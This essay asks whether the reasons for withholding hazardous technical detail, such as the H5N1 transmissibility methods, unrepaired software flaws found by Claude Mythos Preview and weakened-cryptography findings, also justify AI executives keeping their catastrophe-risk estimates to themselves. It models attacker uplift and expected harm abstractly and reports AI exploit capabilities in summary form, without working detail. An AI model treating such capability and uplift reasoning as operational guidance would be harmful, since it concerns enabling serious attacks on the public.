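# Hazardous Technical Detail and Overall Judgments of AI Catastrophic Risk

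## The question, the concept of an information hazard, and what AI leaders have said

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) hold some information that could help a person do serious harm. A team testing a model before release might find a way to make it plan an attack on a power grid, or learn that it can coach a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen. A written account of the method would be enabling detail, meaning information an attacker could use as a step in causing harm. The discovery that the model can do such a thing is a capability finding, a result about what a particular AI system can do. Most people accept that developers should keep at least some of this information private.

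The heads of these companies also have opinions about how the technology will turn out. One of them might say, "I think there is a one in four chance this goes very badly." That statement contains no instructions anyone could follow. It is an attitudinal disclosure, a statement of what the speaker believes or fears, in numbers or in words, without technical content. Still, it concerns the same sort of catastrophe as the attack method, and someone could argue that saying it also does damage. The question is whether the reasons for keeping the method secret ever justify an executive's silence about the odds.

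### What counts as an information hazard

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information, or the prospect of its spreading, will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He deliberately excluded false information, although it also does harm, for instance when it persuades people that a carcinogenic drug is safe. He also excluded commands. A dictator who orders an invasion causes great harm by speaking, but the harm has little to do with what his listeners learn.

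The definition covers only true information, which makes estimates a slightly awkward case. It is hard to call "There is a 25% chance of disaster" true or false, even after the outcome is known. But it can be true that the speaker believes it, and that belief is itself information, particularly when the speaker runs the company. A sincere estimate therefore falls under the definition at least as a report of belief. If the speaker exaggerates, or if the number is badly wrong and people are harmed by acting on it, the problem is misinformation, and the usual remedy is to correct it.

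Bostrom's paper catalogues types of information hazard, five of which matter for AI, including data, idea and attention hazards. A data hazard is a risk from specific data, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard can arise from a general idea without such detail. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and every rival learns from a successful test that the effort can succeed. An attention hazard can arise even when everything is already in the open literature. An adversary must search among countless ways to do harm, and defenders who talk constantly about viral attacks may shorten that search by pointing him towards viruses.

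A signaling hazard arises from what a statement reveals about the person or body that makes it. In Bostrom's example, serious scholars may avoid a subject that attracts cranks because working on it would make them look like cranks themselves. A psychological reaction hazard is the risk that information will distress the people who receive it. Bostrom imagined a dying mother whose only son has died in a war. She will spend her last days in despair if the letter with the news reaches her quickly, but die in peace if the post is slow.

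Bostrom's scheme is broad enough to include embarrassment hazards, such as damage to a firm's brand when unflattering facts come out. In this wide sense, an executive who avoids the subject of catastrophe because the company is about to sell shares is avoiding an information hazard, since the truth might hurt the company. But secrecy about an attack method is justified by the harm that disclosure could do to the public, and only harm to the public could justify withholding an estimate on the same grounds.

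Calling something an information hazard does not settle what to do about it. Bostrom said he was not weighing the harms of information against its benefits, and that anyone drawing policy conclusions would have to. He allowed that thinking about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) might do more harm than good, since people with a good idea will want to share it, but added that one likes to believe such work reduces risk on balance. The worry about discussing catastrophe is therefore respectable and was in print by 2011, but Bostrom presented it only as a possibility.

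### The parts of an estimate

A bare estimate states how likely a catastrophe is without giving the evidence. A complete one includes an event, a time horizon, a condition and a number. Speakers often give only the number, which AI researchers call p(doom), or probability of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people who both answer "10%" may therefore be estimating the probability of different events.

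The horizon matters because a 10% risk over ten years is far more alarming than the same risk over a century. The importance of the condition is easier to miss. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost every field, arrives within ten years. She thinks its arrival would bring a 20% chance of extinction, and that without it AI poses practically no such threat. Her estimate for the decade is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. A colleague who is certain that superintelligence will arrive within the decade, but gives it a 10% chance of causing extinction, also reports 10%. Their estimates match even though they disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive and how dangerous it would be.

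Some AI leaders warn of what could happen under a certain condition without estimating how likely that condition is. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), joined the company's board in September 2026. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment," he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. His statement includes no estimate of how likely people are to build it that way.

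### The public record

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave one of the best-known estimates of p(doom). When an interviewer asked for his figure at a conference in Washington on 17 September 2025, he said he hated the term, then put a 25% chance on things going "really, really badly" and 75% on their going "really, really well". He attached no date. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explained the question as being about AI destroying humanity, but according to the caption of a clip that Windows Central reproduced, the interviewer asked about AI ending "in disaster". Most people would say things had gone very badly if AI led to mass unemployment under a permanent dictatorship, even with nearly everyone still alive. Reporting Amodei's 25% as a probability of extinction therefore adds a claim he did not make. His two figures also add up to 100%, which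 leaves no room for a middling future, so he was probably making a rough division between good and bad outcomes.

The clearest estimate of extinction risk from inside a leading laboratory came a year later from Evan Hubinger, who is not an executive but leads Anthropic's alignment science research team. In September 2026 he responded publicly to the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger as writing that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. His estimate includes an event, a horizon and a number, but the condition has to come from his accompanying remarks. GDN Online reported that he considered the risk from existing models low and worried about technology that might soon develop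 and improve itself. He did not explain how AI would kill everyone, so his figure is a bare estimate in the strict sense.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, told US senators in 2023 that there was a chance "above zero" that AI would kill everyone. He didn't give a percentage for that event, but in 2024 he put 10–20% on a vaguer one, AI going "bad". Both remarks appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025), a company-by-company record of what AI leaders have said about extreme risks.

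Other statements give no number, but they are attitudinal disclosures just as much as a percentage is. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May 2023, reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined a large group of scientists in signing a one-sentence statement. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but gave no probability or time horizon. The organisers wanted to make such risks easier to discuss, and the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* describes the difficulty of voicing concern about the most severe ones. Amodei returned to the subject in a January 2026 essay, warning of a "real danger" of civilization-level damage unless people intervene quickly and well, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

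### Refusing a number

Several AI leaders have declined to give a figure. On 30 July 2026, a reporter on Capitol Hill asked Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. Altman called the odds "very low" but would not give a number or even a range. According to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), he said that anyone who can put an exact figure on doomsday must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future. His reason was the difficulty of knowing the figure, and he did not suggest that giving one would hurt anybody.

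Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has long taken a similar position. *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis* paraphrases him as saying on the Hard Fork podcast in 2024 that it was nonsense to put a probability on the risk. In July 2025 he said that a number "would imply a level of precision that is not there", though he thought the risk was definitely non-zero and probably non-negligible, which he called sobering (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief AI readiness officer, said in an August 2026 interview that the chance of AI wiping out the human race was "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be guessing (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*). In the same interview, she said it would be irresponsible of the company not to talk about existential risk, which is close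 to the opposite of a hazard argument.

No laboratory leader appears to have publicly refused to give an estimate on the grounds that the estimate itself would be dangerous. One of the many scattered interviews may contain such a remark, but no prominent leader is known for this position. Where leaders have said little, there are more obvious explanations. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2025 that the leadership of DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, did not discuss extreme risks, and cited a report that Beijing had told the company not to engage with the media without approval. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed existential concerns as "complete B.S.", so he had no alarming estimate to withhold. Claims that publishing such estimates does harm have come from critics instead. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026), for example, endorsed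 a complaint that technologists were irresponsibly spreading fear.

The two grounds for refusing to give a figure have different implications. Someone who thinks the odds are unknowable has no figure to give a regulator in private either, and should become more willing to offer one as evidence accumulates. Someone who thinks the figure is dangerous could share it in confidence with people who will not misuse it, and on some versions of the worry should become more reluctant as the evidence improves, because disclosing a well-founded number reveals more. Even someone who thinks the odds are unknowable can offer a guess and label it as one. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of catastrophe at 10–20%, but has also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin,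 2026) reports that, speaking to the BBC in September 2026, he still called a one-in-ten risk of human extinction from AI in the next ten years "not unreasonable".

### The argument for silence

Since nobody prominent has made the hazard argument on an executive's behalf, it needs setting out from scratch, in a form that its defenders could accept:

1. A person may withhold information that raises expected harm, if the harm is great enough.
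2. An executive's estimate of the chance of catastrophe raises expected harm.
3. That harm outweighs the public's interest in hearing the estimate.
4. Silence prevents the harm, and does so without deceiving anyone.

If all four hold, the executive is permitted to withhold the estimate. More would be needed to show that the executive must withhold it or may say something soothing instead of the truth.

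Premise 1 makes secrecy about attack methods reasonable, and few people would reject it outright. "Expected harm" means the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, compared with what would happen if the executive said nothing. If the same estimate has already been widely reported, repeating it may add very little harm.

The size of the catastrophe does not make the weighing in premise 3 favour silence, because it multiplies the harms and benefits of speaking equally. With roughly eight billion people alive, a statement that raised the probability of extinction by one in a million would cause 8,000 deaths in expectation. If hearing the estimate instead leads voters or legislators to demand precautions that lower the probability by one in a million, the statement saves 8,000 lives in expectation. The weighing depends on whether the statement raises or lowers the probability,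 and by how much, and on what the public is owed when a company imposes a risk on it.

The record casts some doubt on the half of premise 4 that concerns deception. Coxon wrote in his resignation post that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, and added, "I hear the same people express fear privately." This is one former employee's account, and he named nobody. If it is accurate, those executives are softening their views, which premise 4 does not cover. Complete silence is also rare. Altman, Hassabis and Ibrahim all declined to give a number but then described the odds in words. A leader who withheld a number for fear of its effects would also have to withhold "very low" and "non-negligible", insofar as those phrases have the same effects.

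Most of the dispute is about premise 2, which combines four separate claims about how an estimate could do harm. In the enabling version, the estimate helps an attacker directly. This help is measured as uplift, which is how much a piece of information raises the attacker's chance of success over what he could achieve with what was already available to him. In the leaking version, the estimate is harmless in itself, but a listener can infer something secret from it. If a chief executive's estimate jumped from 10% to 40% in the week after an internal test, a rival might guess what the test had found. This is a signaling hazard in Bostrom's sense.

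In the attention version, the warning attracts interest in AI. After reading that AI could bring down civilization, a terrorist group, or a government that has so far ignored the field, may decide that AI is worth acquiring. In the belief version, the estimate changes what ordinary people, investors or other developers expect, and their response causes the harm, even if there is no attacker and no secret is revealed. The harm comes either through distress or because the estimate is a self-fulfilling forecast, one whose publication makes the predicted outcome more likely. This is the only version in which it hardly matters how well-founded the number is. A wild guess gives an attacker no help and discloses no test result, but if it comes from someone people trust, it can frighten them as much as a careful calculation would.

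## Why some technical findings are justifiably withheld

Premise 1, that a person may withhold information if sharing it would raise expected harm, is easiest to accept for an attack method. If certain features of the method justify keeping it secret, an executive can use the same justification for withholding a risk estimate only to the extent that the estimate has those features too.

### How detail helps an attacker

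Most people who want to cause a catastrophe can't, because an attack usually takes several steps, including at least one that they can't complete alone. Hazardous technical detail does harm by getting them past that step.

Suppose an attack has four steps, all of which must succeed. The attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of the first three, but only a 1% chance of completing the fourth. His overall chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.7%. A paper that raises his chance at the fourth step to 50% raises his overall chance to about 36%, while a paper that makes him certain to complete one of the easy steps raises it only to about 0.8%. The numbers are invented, and the steps of a real attack are rarely independent, but the example shows why two papers that look equally alarming can help an attacker by very different amounts.

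Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, compared the attacker's problem to a puzzle. The hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous to publish, and any piece is less hazardous while many others are still missing. If the attacker in the example also had only a 1% chance at the third step, his overall chance would be 0.4% even with the paper on the fourth. The hardest piece may be a practical skill rather than an experimental result, and people seldom write such skills down.

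The hazard also depends on who might read the paper. As Lewis and colleagues pointed out, even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, whereas one person can exploit a flaw in a bank's software. If the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, they probably know the easily discovered facts already, so publishing those facts mainly helps defenders. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, even an easy discovery may be beyond most of them, so publishing it could be dangerous.

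### The expected-harm comparison

Let q0 be the yearly chance of an attack if the author keeps a finding private, q1 the yearly chance if she publishes it, and H the harm that an attack would do. Publication then adds an expected harm each year of

(q1 − q0) × H

and she is justified in withholding the finding when this exceeds the yearly value of publishing it, measured in the same units.

If publishing a paper raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people from 0.10% to 0.11%, it would cause an average of one additional attack every ten thousand years, or 100 expected deaths a year. The author should still publish if the paper would also help vaccine makers save 150 lives a year, but if it would help them save only 40, she should withhold it or find a way to give it to the vaccine makers alone.

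Withholding a finding is justified only if q1 is higher than q0, which requires that an attacker could use the content and that it is not already available to him. It must also be possible to keep the finding secret, because q0 includes the chance that it leaks or that somebody else makes the same finding. If a rival laboratory is certain to publish the same result in six months, withholding it in the example prevents about 50 expected deaths in total. That may still be worthwhile, especially if defenders can use the six months to prepare.

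Finally, defenders must lose less from secrecy than attackers do. Defenders may need the finding to build a countermeasure, check whether the danger is real, or avoid an accident. When Australian researchers found in 2001 that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, their government favoured publication partly because another group might otherwise accidentally make something far worse. Some of the benefit of publishing comes from better defences preventing attacks. Those prevented attacks can be counted as either a lower q1 or a higher value of publishing, but counting them as both would bias the comparison towards publication.

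Nobody can measure the yearly chance of an attack to a hundredth of a percentage point, and a careful estimate of q1 − q0 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Lewis and colleagues thought such uncertainty was usually a reason for caution, since underestimating a hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it. But one of their own cases shows that caution can also do harm. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralize, and they left its genetic sequence out of their papers. This made the toxin harder for a poisoner to obtain, but it also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. The secrecy also made a mistake harder to catch. When other laboratories received samples of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original ones on both the novelty of the sequence and the toxin's resistance to antitoxins.

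### The bird flu papers

The best-documented argument over these conditions began in September 2011, when the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious in ferrets, which influenza researchers use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to review both. The board could make recommendations but had no legal authority over publication, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

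In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It did so because it believed that the details would help someone make a dangerous virus, and that health officials could use the warning without them. The official statements, in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), also describe a plan to give the details securely to people with a legitimate need for them.

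Meanwhile, those involved spoke freely about the danger. The press statement announcing the board's recommendation reported the papers' conclusion that H5N1 had more potential than scientists had believed to become transmissible among mammals, perhaps including humans. In January 2012 the board's members explained their recommendation in *Science*, calling the potential risk of public harm unusually high and writing that a pandemic or deliberate release of a transmissible strain "would be an unimaginable catastrophe for which the world is currently inadequately prepared". Fouchier called his own virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", as quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

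Before the experiments, nobody knew whether H5N1 could become able to spread between mammals. Announcing that it could was an idea hazard, since an attacker would learn that making such a virus was feasible. The board members accepted that risk because they reasoned that society could then start preparing for one to arise naturally. They were willing to publish the virus's capability and their fears about it, and asked only that the instructions for making it stay private.

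In February 2012 the World Health Organization gathered 22 participants, who read the full and redacted versions of the papers under tight security and agreed that redacting them was not viable. Nobody had a practical way to get the details to all the laboratories that needed them, in many countries, while keeping them confidential. Some participants added that knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing parts anyway, because the methods were not new. On this view, secrecy would have failed, and attempting it would have deprived disease surveillance of useful information.

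The board reversed itself at the end of March, after the authors had revised and clarified their manuscripts. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. The majority's reasons appear in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). As the majority now understood the data, the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the papers would not immediately help an attacker. New information about the virus in the wild suggested that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance. The majority also feared that withholding the work would damage international cooperation against influenza.

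The six dissenters read the same revised manuscript and concluded that Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling". They doubted that surveillance teams could make much use of the mutations soon, and worried that focusing on them might distract from more important mutations arising naturally. They wanted even the manuscript's conclusions withheld, although the central conclusion had been public for months.

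Critics gave less flattering accounts of the board's reversal. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert who thought nobody should have funded the research, called the decision practical because much of the information was already public. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reports that Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, charged in a leaked letter that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to obtain a reversal. The National Institutes of Health, which had funded the work, rejected the charge. Even if Osterholm was right, the majority kept to the principle behind the original request by insisting that the paper contain nothing further that would enable someone to build a virus both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air.

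### Unrepaired software

Secrecy is more likely to work when the people who need a finding are few and easy to identify. For example, the maintainers of a program can repair a flaw in it, and until they do, almost everyone else who learns the details is either a bystander or a potential attacker.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at finding such flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that a user could direct it to find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. In one test they gave it Firefox flaws that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found and Mozilla had since repaired. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Engineers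 with no formal security training asked it for an attack in the evening and had a complete one the next morning.

Anthropic published the capability finding in considerable detail, along with its overall judgment that the transition to models with this capability might be "tumultuous". It withheld details of the unrepaired flaws, which made up more than 99% of those it had found, because Carlini and colleagues considered it irresponsible to disclose them. They discussed some flaws in the abstract, without naming the project, and described others fully once a repair existed, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD.

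Anthropic acknowledged that withholding the reports made its claims hard to verify, and as a partial remedy it published cryptographic hashes of some of them. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a document. Changing even a comma produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second document with the same string. When Anthropic releases a report, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed since the hash was published. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party.

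The practice has since grown into a public ledger, which held 7,349 entries by 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The entries cover findings by Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Before Anthropic notifies a maintainer, an entry contains only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity ratings after notification and reveals the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure window closes.

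A matching hash shows that nobody has altered a report, but not that the report is correct. The commitment dates also come from Anthropic's own records, and some are earlier than the day the hash first appeared on the page. The outside security firms that Anthropic hired confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, which is better evidence that the flaws are real.

Critics have attacked the secrecy on two of the conditions. In a June brief, the security blog flyingpenguin (2026) complained that withholding details slows the checking of Anthropic's claims, and reported that independent teams had reproduced the showcase findings with cheaper models, some of them freely downloadable. If ordinary attackers can find the same flaws with tools they already have, q0 is higher than Anthropic supposed and secrecy achieves less. This is a serious point, but Anthropic had already announced the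 showcase findings, and a flaw is easier to find again once someone has said that it exists. The reproductions therefore do not establish that attackers would have found the thousands of others.

Slow repairs are a bigger difficulty. By November, Anthropic knew of repairs for 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities it had reported to maintainers, about 12%. The promise to publish within 135 days, as Carlini and colleagues worded it, applies even if the maintainer has done nothing, so attackers would get the details of an unrepaired flaw. But without a deadline, maintainers would have less reason to hurry, and users could remain exposed for years to a danger nobody had told them about.

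### Weaknesses in cryptography

In July 2026, Anthropic published improved attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained that neither attack affected any system in use. The findings would have been of little use to attackers, but they helped cryptographers better understand which designs to trust.

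On 2 December 2026 three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography currently in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agencies judged these to pose no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). A threat can be significant without being immediate or widespread, so the two descriptions are compatible, but readers had to work that out themselves.

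Three days later, the companies identified themselves as Anthropic and OpenAI in a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They judged the weaknesses not to be an immediate threat to the public. They also said the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected, and that both companies would move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

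The companies restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries, or the names of the affected algorithms. A capable attacker who knew the names alone would know where to find a weakness and could skip a long search. The companies gave no reason for withholding the dates, but perhaps the dates would have shown competitors how quickly an unreleased model can do such work. Though they withheld even these details, the companies still published their judgment of the overall threat.

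Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, commented on the agencies' announcement a day before the joint statement appeared. Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) agreed that responsible disclosure is essential for discoveries that could threaten systems in use, particularly when people need time to assess and repair the problem. But she opposed slowing down discovery itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical results will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The companies cited her in their statement to support continuing their research.

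Her argument also implies that if others will find the same weaknesses, withholding them only gives defenders more time. That can be enough if defenders already have a way to use it. Here they had replacement standards ready and could begin adopting them without knowing how the old algorithms fail. Vaccine researchers are much worse off without the details of a new virus, which is one reason redaction was harder to defend for bird flu.

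Keeping the details private also had drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Something similar had happened in November, when Anthropic privately showed cryptographers a different set of results, about the lattice mathematics behind some of the newer standards. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes how rumours spread before publication, and how people took the existence of an expert review group as a sign of catastrophe. The experts then found no practical break in the standards. Knodel blamed impatient commentators and thought everyone should have waited for the disclosure. That is fair, but the rumours also suggest that people may imagine something worse than the truth when they know a secret exists and have no trustworthy account of how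 serious it is.

### Research kept private by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, adopted one of the field's broadest secrecy policies. Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. For its new work, MIRI thus reversed scientists' usual presumption in favour of publication.

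Soares gave several reasons for this, most of them practical. The institute was in a hurry, and its researchers expected to make faster progress if they did not have to write up half-formed ideas or justify their intuitions to a wide audience. He also doubted that outsiders would get much from those ideas. Another reason was the hazard that a better basic understanding of AI might help people build more powerful systems. Soares thought this worry reasonable, though he did not treat it as established for each result. He also said that researchers thought more freely when they could share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only before releasing it more widely.

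MIRI worried mostly that developers with ordinary motives, rather than attackers, might use an insight to build dangerous AI sooner. The expected-harm comparison still applies, with q0 and q1 as the chances of an AI catastrophe rather than of an attack. The insight must still be something that those developers could use and did not already have. This is harder to judge than whether a software flaw works, because the harm depends on a long chain of later research. Withholding by default also holds back many results that would have been harmless to publish, and outsiders cannot check any of them for mistakes.

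MIRI's policy of keeping research private did not stop its leaders from publishing very pessimistic views. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why he expected powerful AI to kill everyone. He and Soares drew the same conclusion about superintelligence built with anything like present techniques in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI may have changed its strategy in the years between the policy and these works, but it had never treated the danger itself as a secret. When Soares announced the policy in 2018, he cited the urgency of reducing existential risk as one of the reasons for it.

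## What a bare estimate reveals to a listener

Suppose an attacker expects the head of an AI company to put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and then hears her say 25%. He has learned that she is more worried than he thought. The enabling version of premise 2 requires more than this, because a company can justify withholding information on these grounds only if an attacker could use it. The attacker in the earlier four-step example had a 1% chance of completing the fourth step, and hearing the estimate does not change that, because he cannot learn from it which experiment to try or which program to examine. He may become more interested in AI, but then the harm comes from attention, and a frightening speech with no number in it could have the same effect.

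### Why nobody can turn the number into a method

An estimate leaves out nearly everything that went into it. One executive might say 25% because she expects somebody to use a model to design a pathogen, and another because he expects two nuclear powers to fight over the technology, even though he has seen nothing alarming in his own company's tests. An attacker who hears only the number can't tell whether the executive had pathogens in mind, let alone which step in making one has become easier.

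Knowing what sort of evidence the executive relied on would hardly help the listener work out the details. Suppose her estimate depends on just twenty tests, each of which a model either passes or fails. The results can come out in 2^20 ways, or about a million. If she answers in whole percentages, she has only 101 answers to choose from, so each answer fits more than 10,000 sets of results on average. AI leaders usually give rounder numbers, such as Amodei's 25% or Musk's 10–20%, and each of those fits even more sets of results.

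Shortness alone does not make an estimate safe. The algorithm names that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld amount to only a few words, and in the technical sense, picking one algorithm out of a hundred conveys about as much information as picking a whole percentage. But an attacker who knows the name can study the algorithm, whereas one who hears "25%" learns only the executive's opinion. The executive could make the number dangerous by agreeing with an accomplice beforehand that 25% stands for a particular algorithm, but then the accomplice must already have the list.

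### An insider's estimate as evidence

The version of premise 2 in which an estimate leaks information is harder to dismiss. An executive sees test results that outsiders don't, and her estimate presumably depends on them. Even if a listener cannot use the estimate directly, he may be able to infer something about the results from it.

The theory behind this worry comes from Aumann (1976). *Agreeing to Disagree* considers two people who have the same priors, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. It proves that if their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, however much their private information differs. Common knowledge is a demanding condition, because both people must know the probabilities, each must know that the other knows them, and so on without end. The intuition is that disagreement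 is evidence. If a man trusts a woman's reasoning and knows that she started from the same beliefs, then her higher estimate must mean that she has seen something he hasn't, and he should raise his own.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that two such people can reach the same figure without ever describing their evidence. They take turns stating their probabilities, and each revises after hearing the other. The result holds as long as there are only finitely many things either could have observed. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage quoted on Econlib, called knowledge of another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". If they are right, an executive who gives a bare estimate might seem to reveal a great deal.

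A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* uses dice to show when a listener can work out the evidence behind a bare estimate. Two players each roll a fair die in secret, and one of them states the probability that the rolls match. She will say one in six whatever she rolled, so the other player learns nothing about her roll. Now suppose both dice are slightly unfair, with probabilities of 16.4%, 16.5%, 16.6%, 16.7%, 16.8% and 17.0% for faces one to six. If she rolls a six, she will put the chance of a match at 17.0%. No other roll would lead her to that figure, so the other player knows what she rolled.

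Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that the unfair dice are the normal case. If someone set the probabilities in such a problem at random, two different observations would almost never lead to exactly the same estimate. Exchanging estimates once would then, "with probability 1", bring both people to the estimate they would have reached by sharing all their evidence. This appears to contradict the claim that nobody can work back from an estimate to the evidence behind it.

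The second player can decode 17.0% only because he has a table of every roll the first player could have made and what she would say after each. The first player also has to state the figure to a tenth of a percentage point. If she rounded to the nearest 5%, she would say 15% whatever she rolled. Outsiders have no such table for an executive. They don't know everything she might have seen or how much each finding would change her estimate, and they may not share her priors. The reviewer imagined an ordinary person trying to make this inference and getting stuck: "So your credence is now 70%, which implies ... umm ... I got nothing".

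Even a listener with a perfect table could only pick out an entry he had already written. If the entry reads "a way around the model's safeguards", he still has to find that way himself. A rival laboratory might find the estimate more useful than an attacker would. If its researchers were unsure which of two approaches would work, but knew that success with one would frighten the executive much more than success with the other, her estimate could help them choose. However, they would have to know her very well and be confident that nothing else had changed her mind.

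A bare estimate can also leave a listener unsure how much evidence there is. In another of the reviewer's examples, a coin is equally likely to be biased towards heads or towards tails, and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Somebody flips it twice, and two people each see one of the flips. If both see heads, both will say there is a 90% chance that the coin favours heads. A listener can't tell whether they saw the same flip, which would make the chance 90%, or different flips, which would make it 99%. Similarly, if five people at one company all say 20%, an outsider can't tell whether they have five separate alarming findings or only one.

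An interviewer may not learn much more by asking for an estimate repeatedly. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved in *Rational Dialogues* that any finite sequence of stated probabilities, however erratic, could come from a conversation between two perfectly rational people, unless one person claims to be certain and the other does not immediately agree. In one of their examples, two people take turns saying "one quarter" twice each, and then both switch to three quarters.

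The opening "one quarter" reveals nothing, because the speaker would have said it whatever he had observed. But each repetition rules out the observations that would have led him to say zero or one instead. The participants can follow this because each knows what the other might have seen. To somebody reading only the transcript, the jump seems unexplained. Most people who hear an executive's interviews are more like that reader than like the participants. But a well-informed rival could be somewhere in between, and even an unchanged estimate might tell him something.

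### What a sudden change reveals

An outsider can learn something when the executive changes her mind, even without a complete table. He needs only a rough idea of how often she does so with and without a discovery.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has made a secret breakthrough. He thinks its chief executive would be 50% likely to suddenly triple her public estimate of the risk of catastrophe, say from 8% to 24%, if the company had made one, but only 5% likely if it hadn't. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any others.

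Among 1,000 companies in this position, 100 would have made a breakthrough, and 50 of their executives would triple their estimates. Of the executives at the other 900, 45 would triple theirs anyway. So 50 of the 95 executives who triple their estimates have a breakthrough to hide, and a rival who hears the new figure should raise his belief that there is one from 10% to about 53%. Of the 905 who leave their estimates alone, 50 also have a breakthrough, so an unchanged estimate should lower his belief to about 5.5%.

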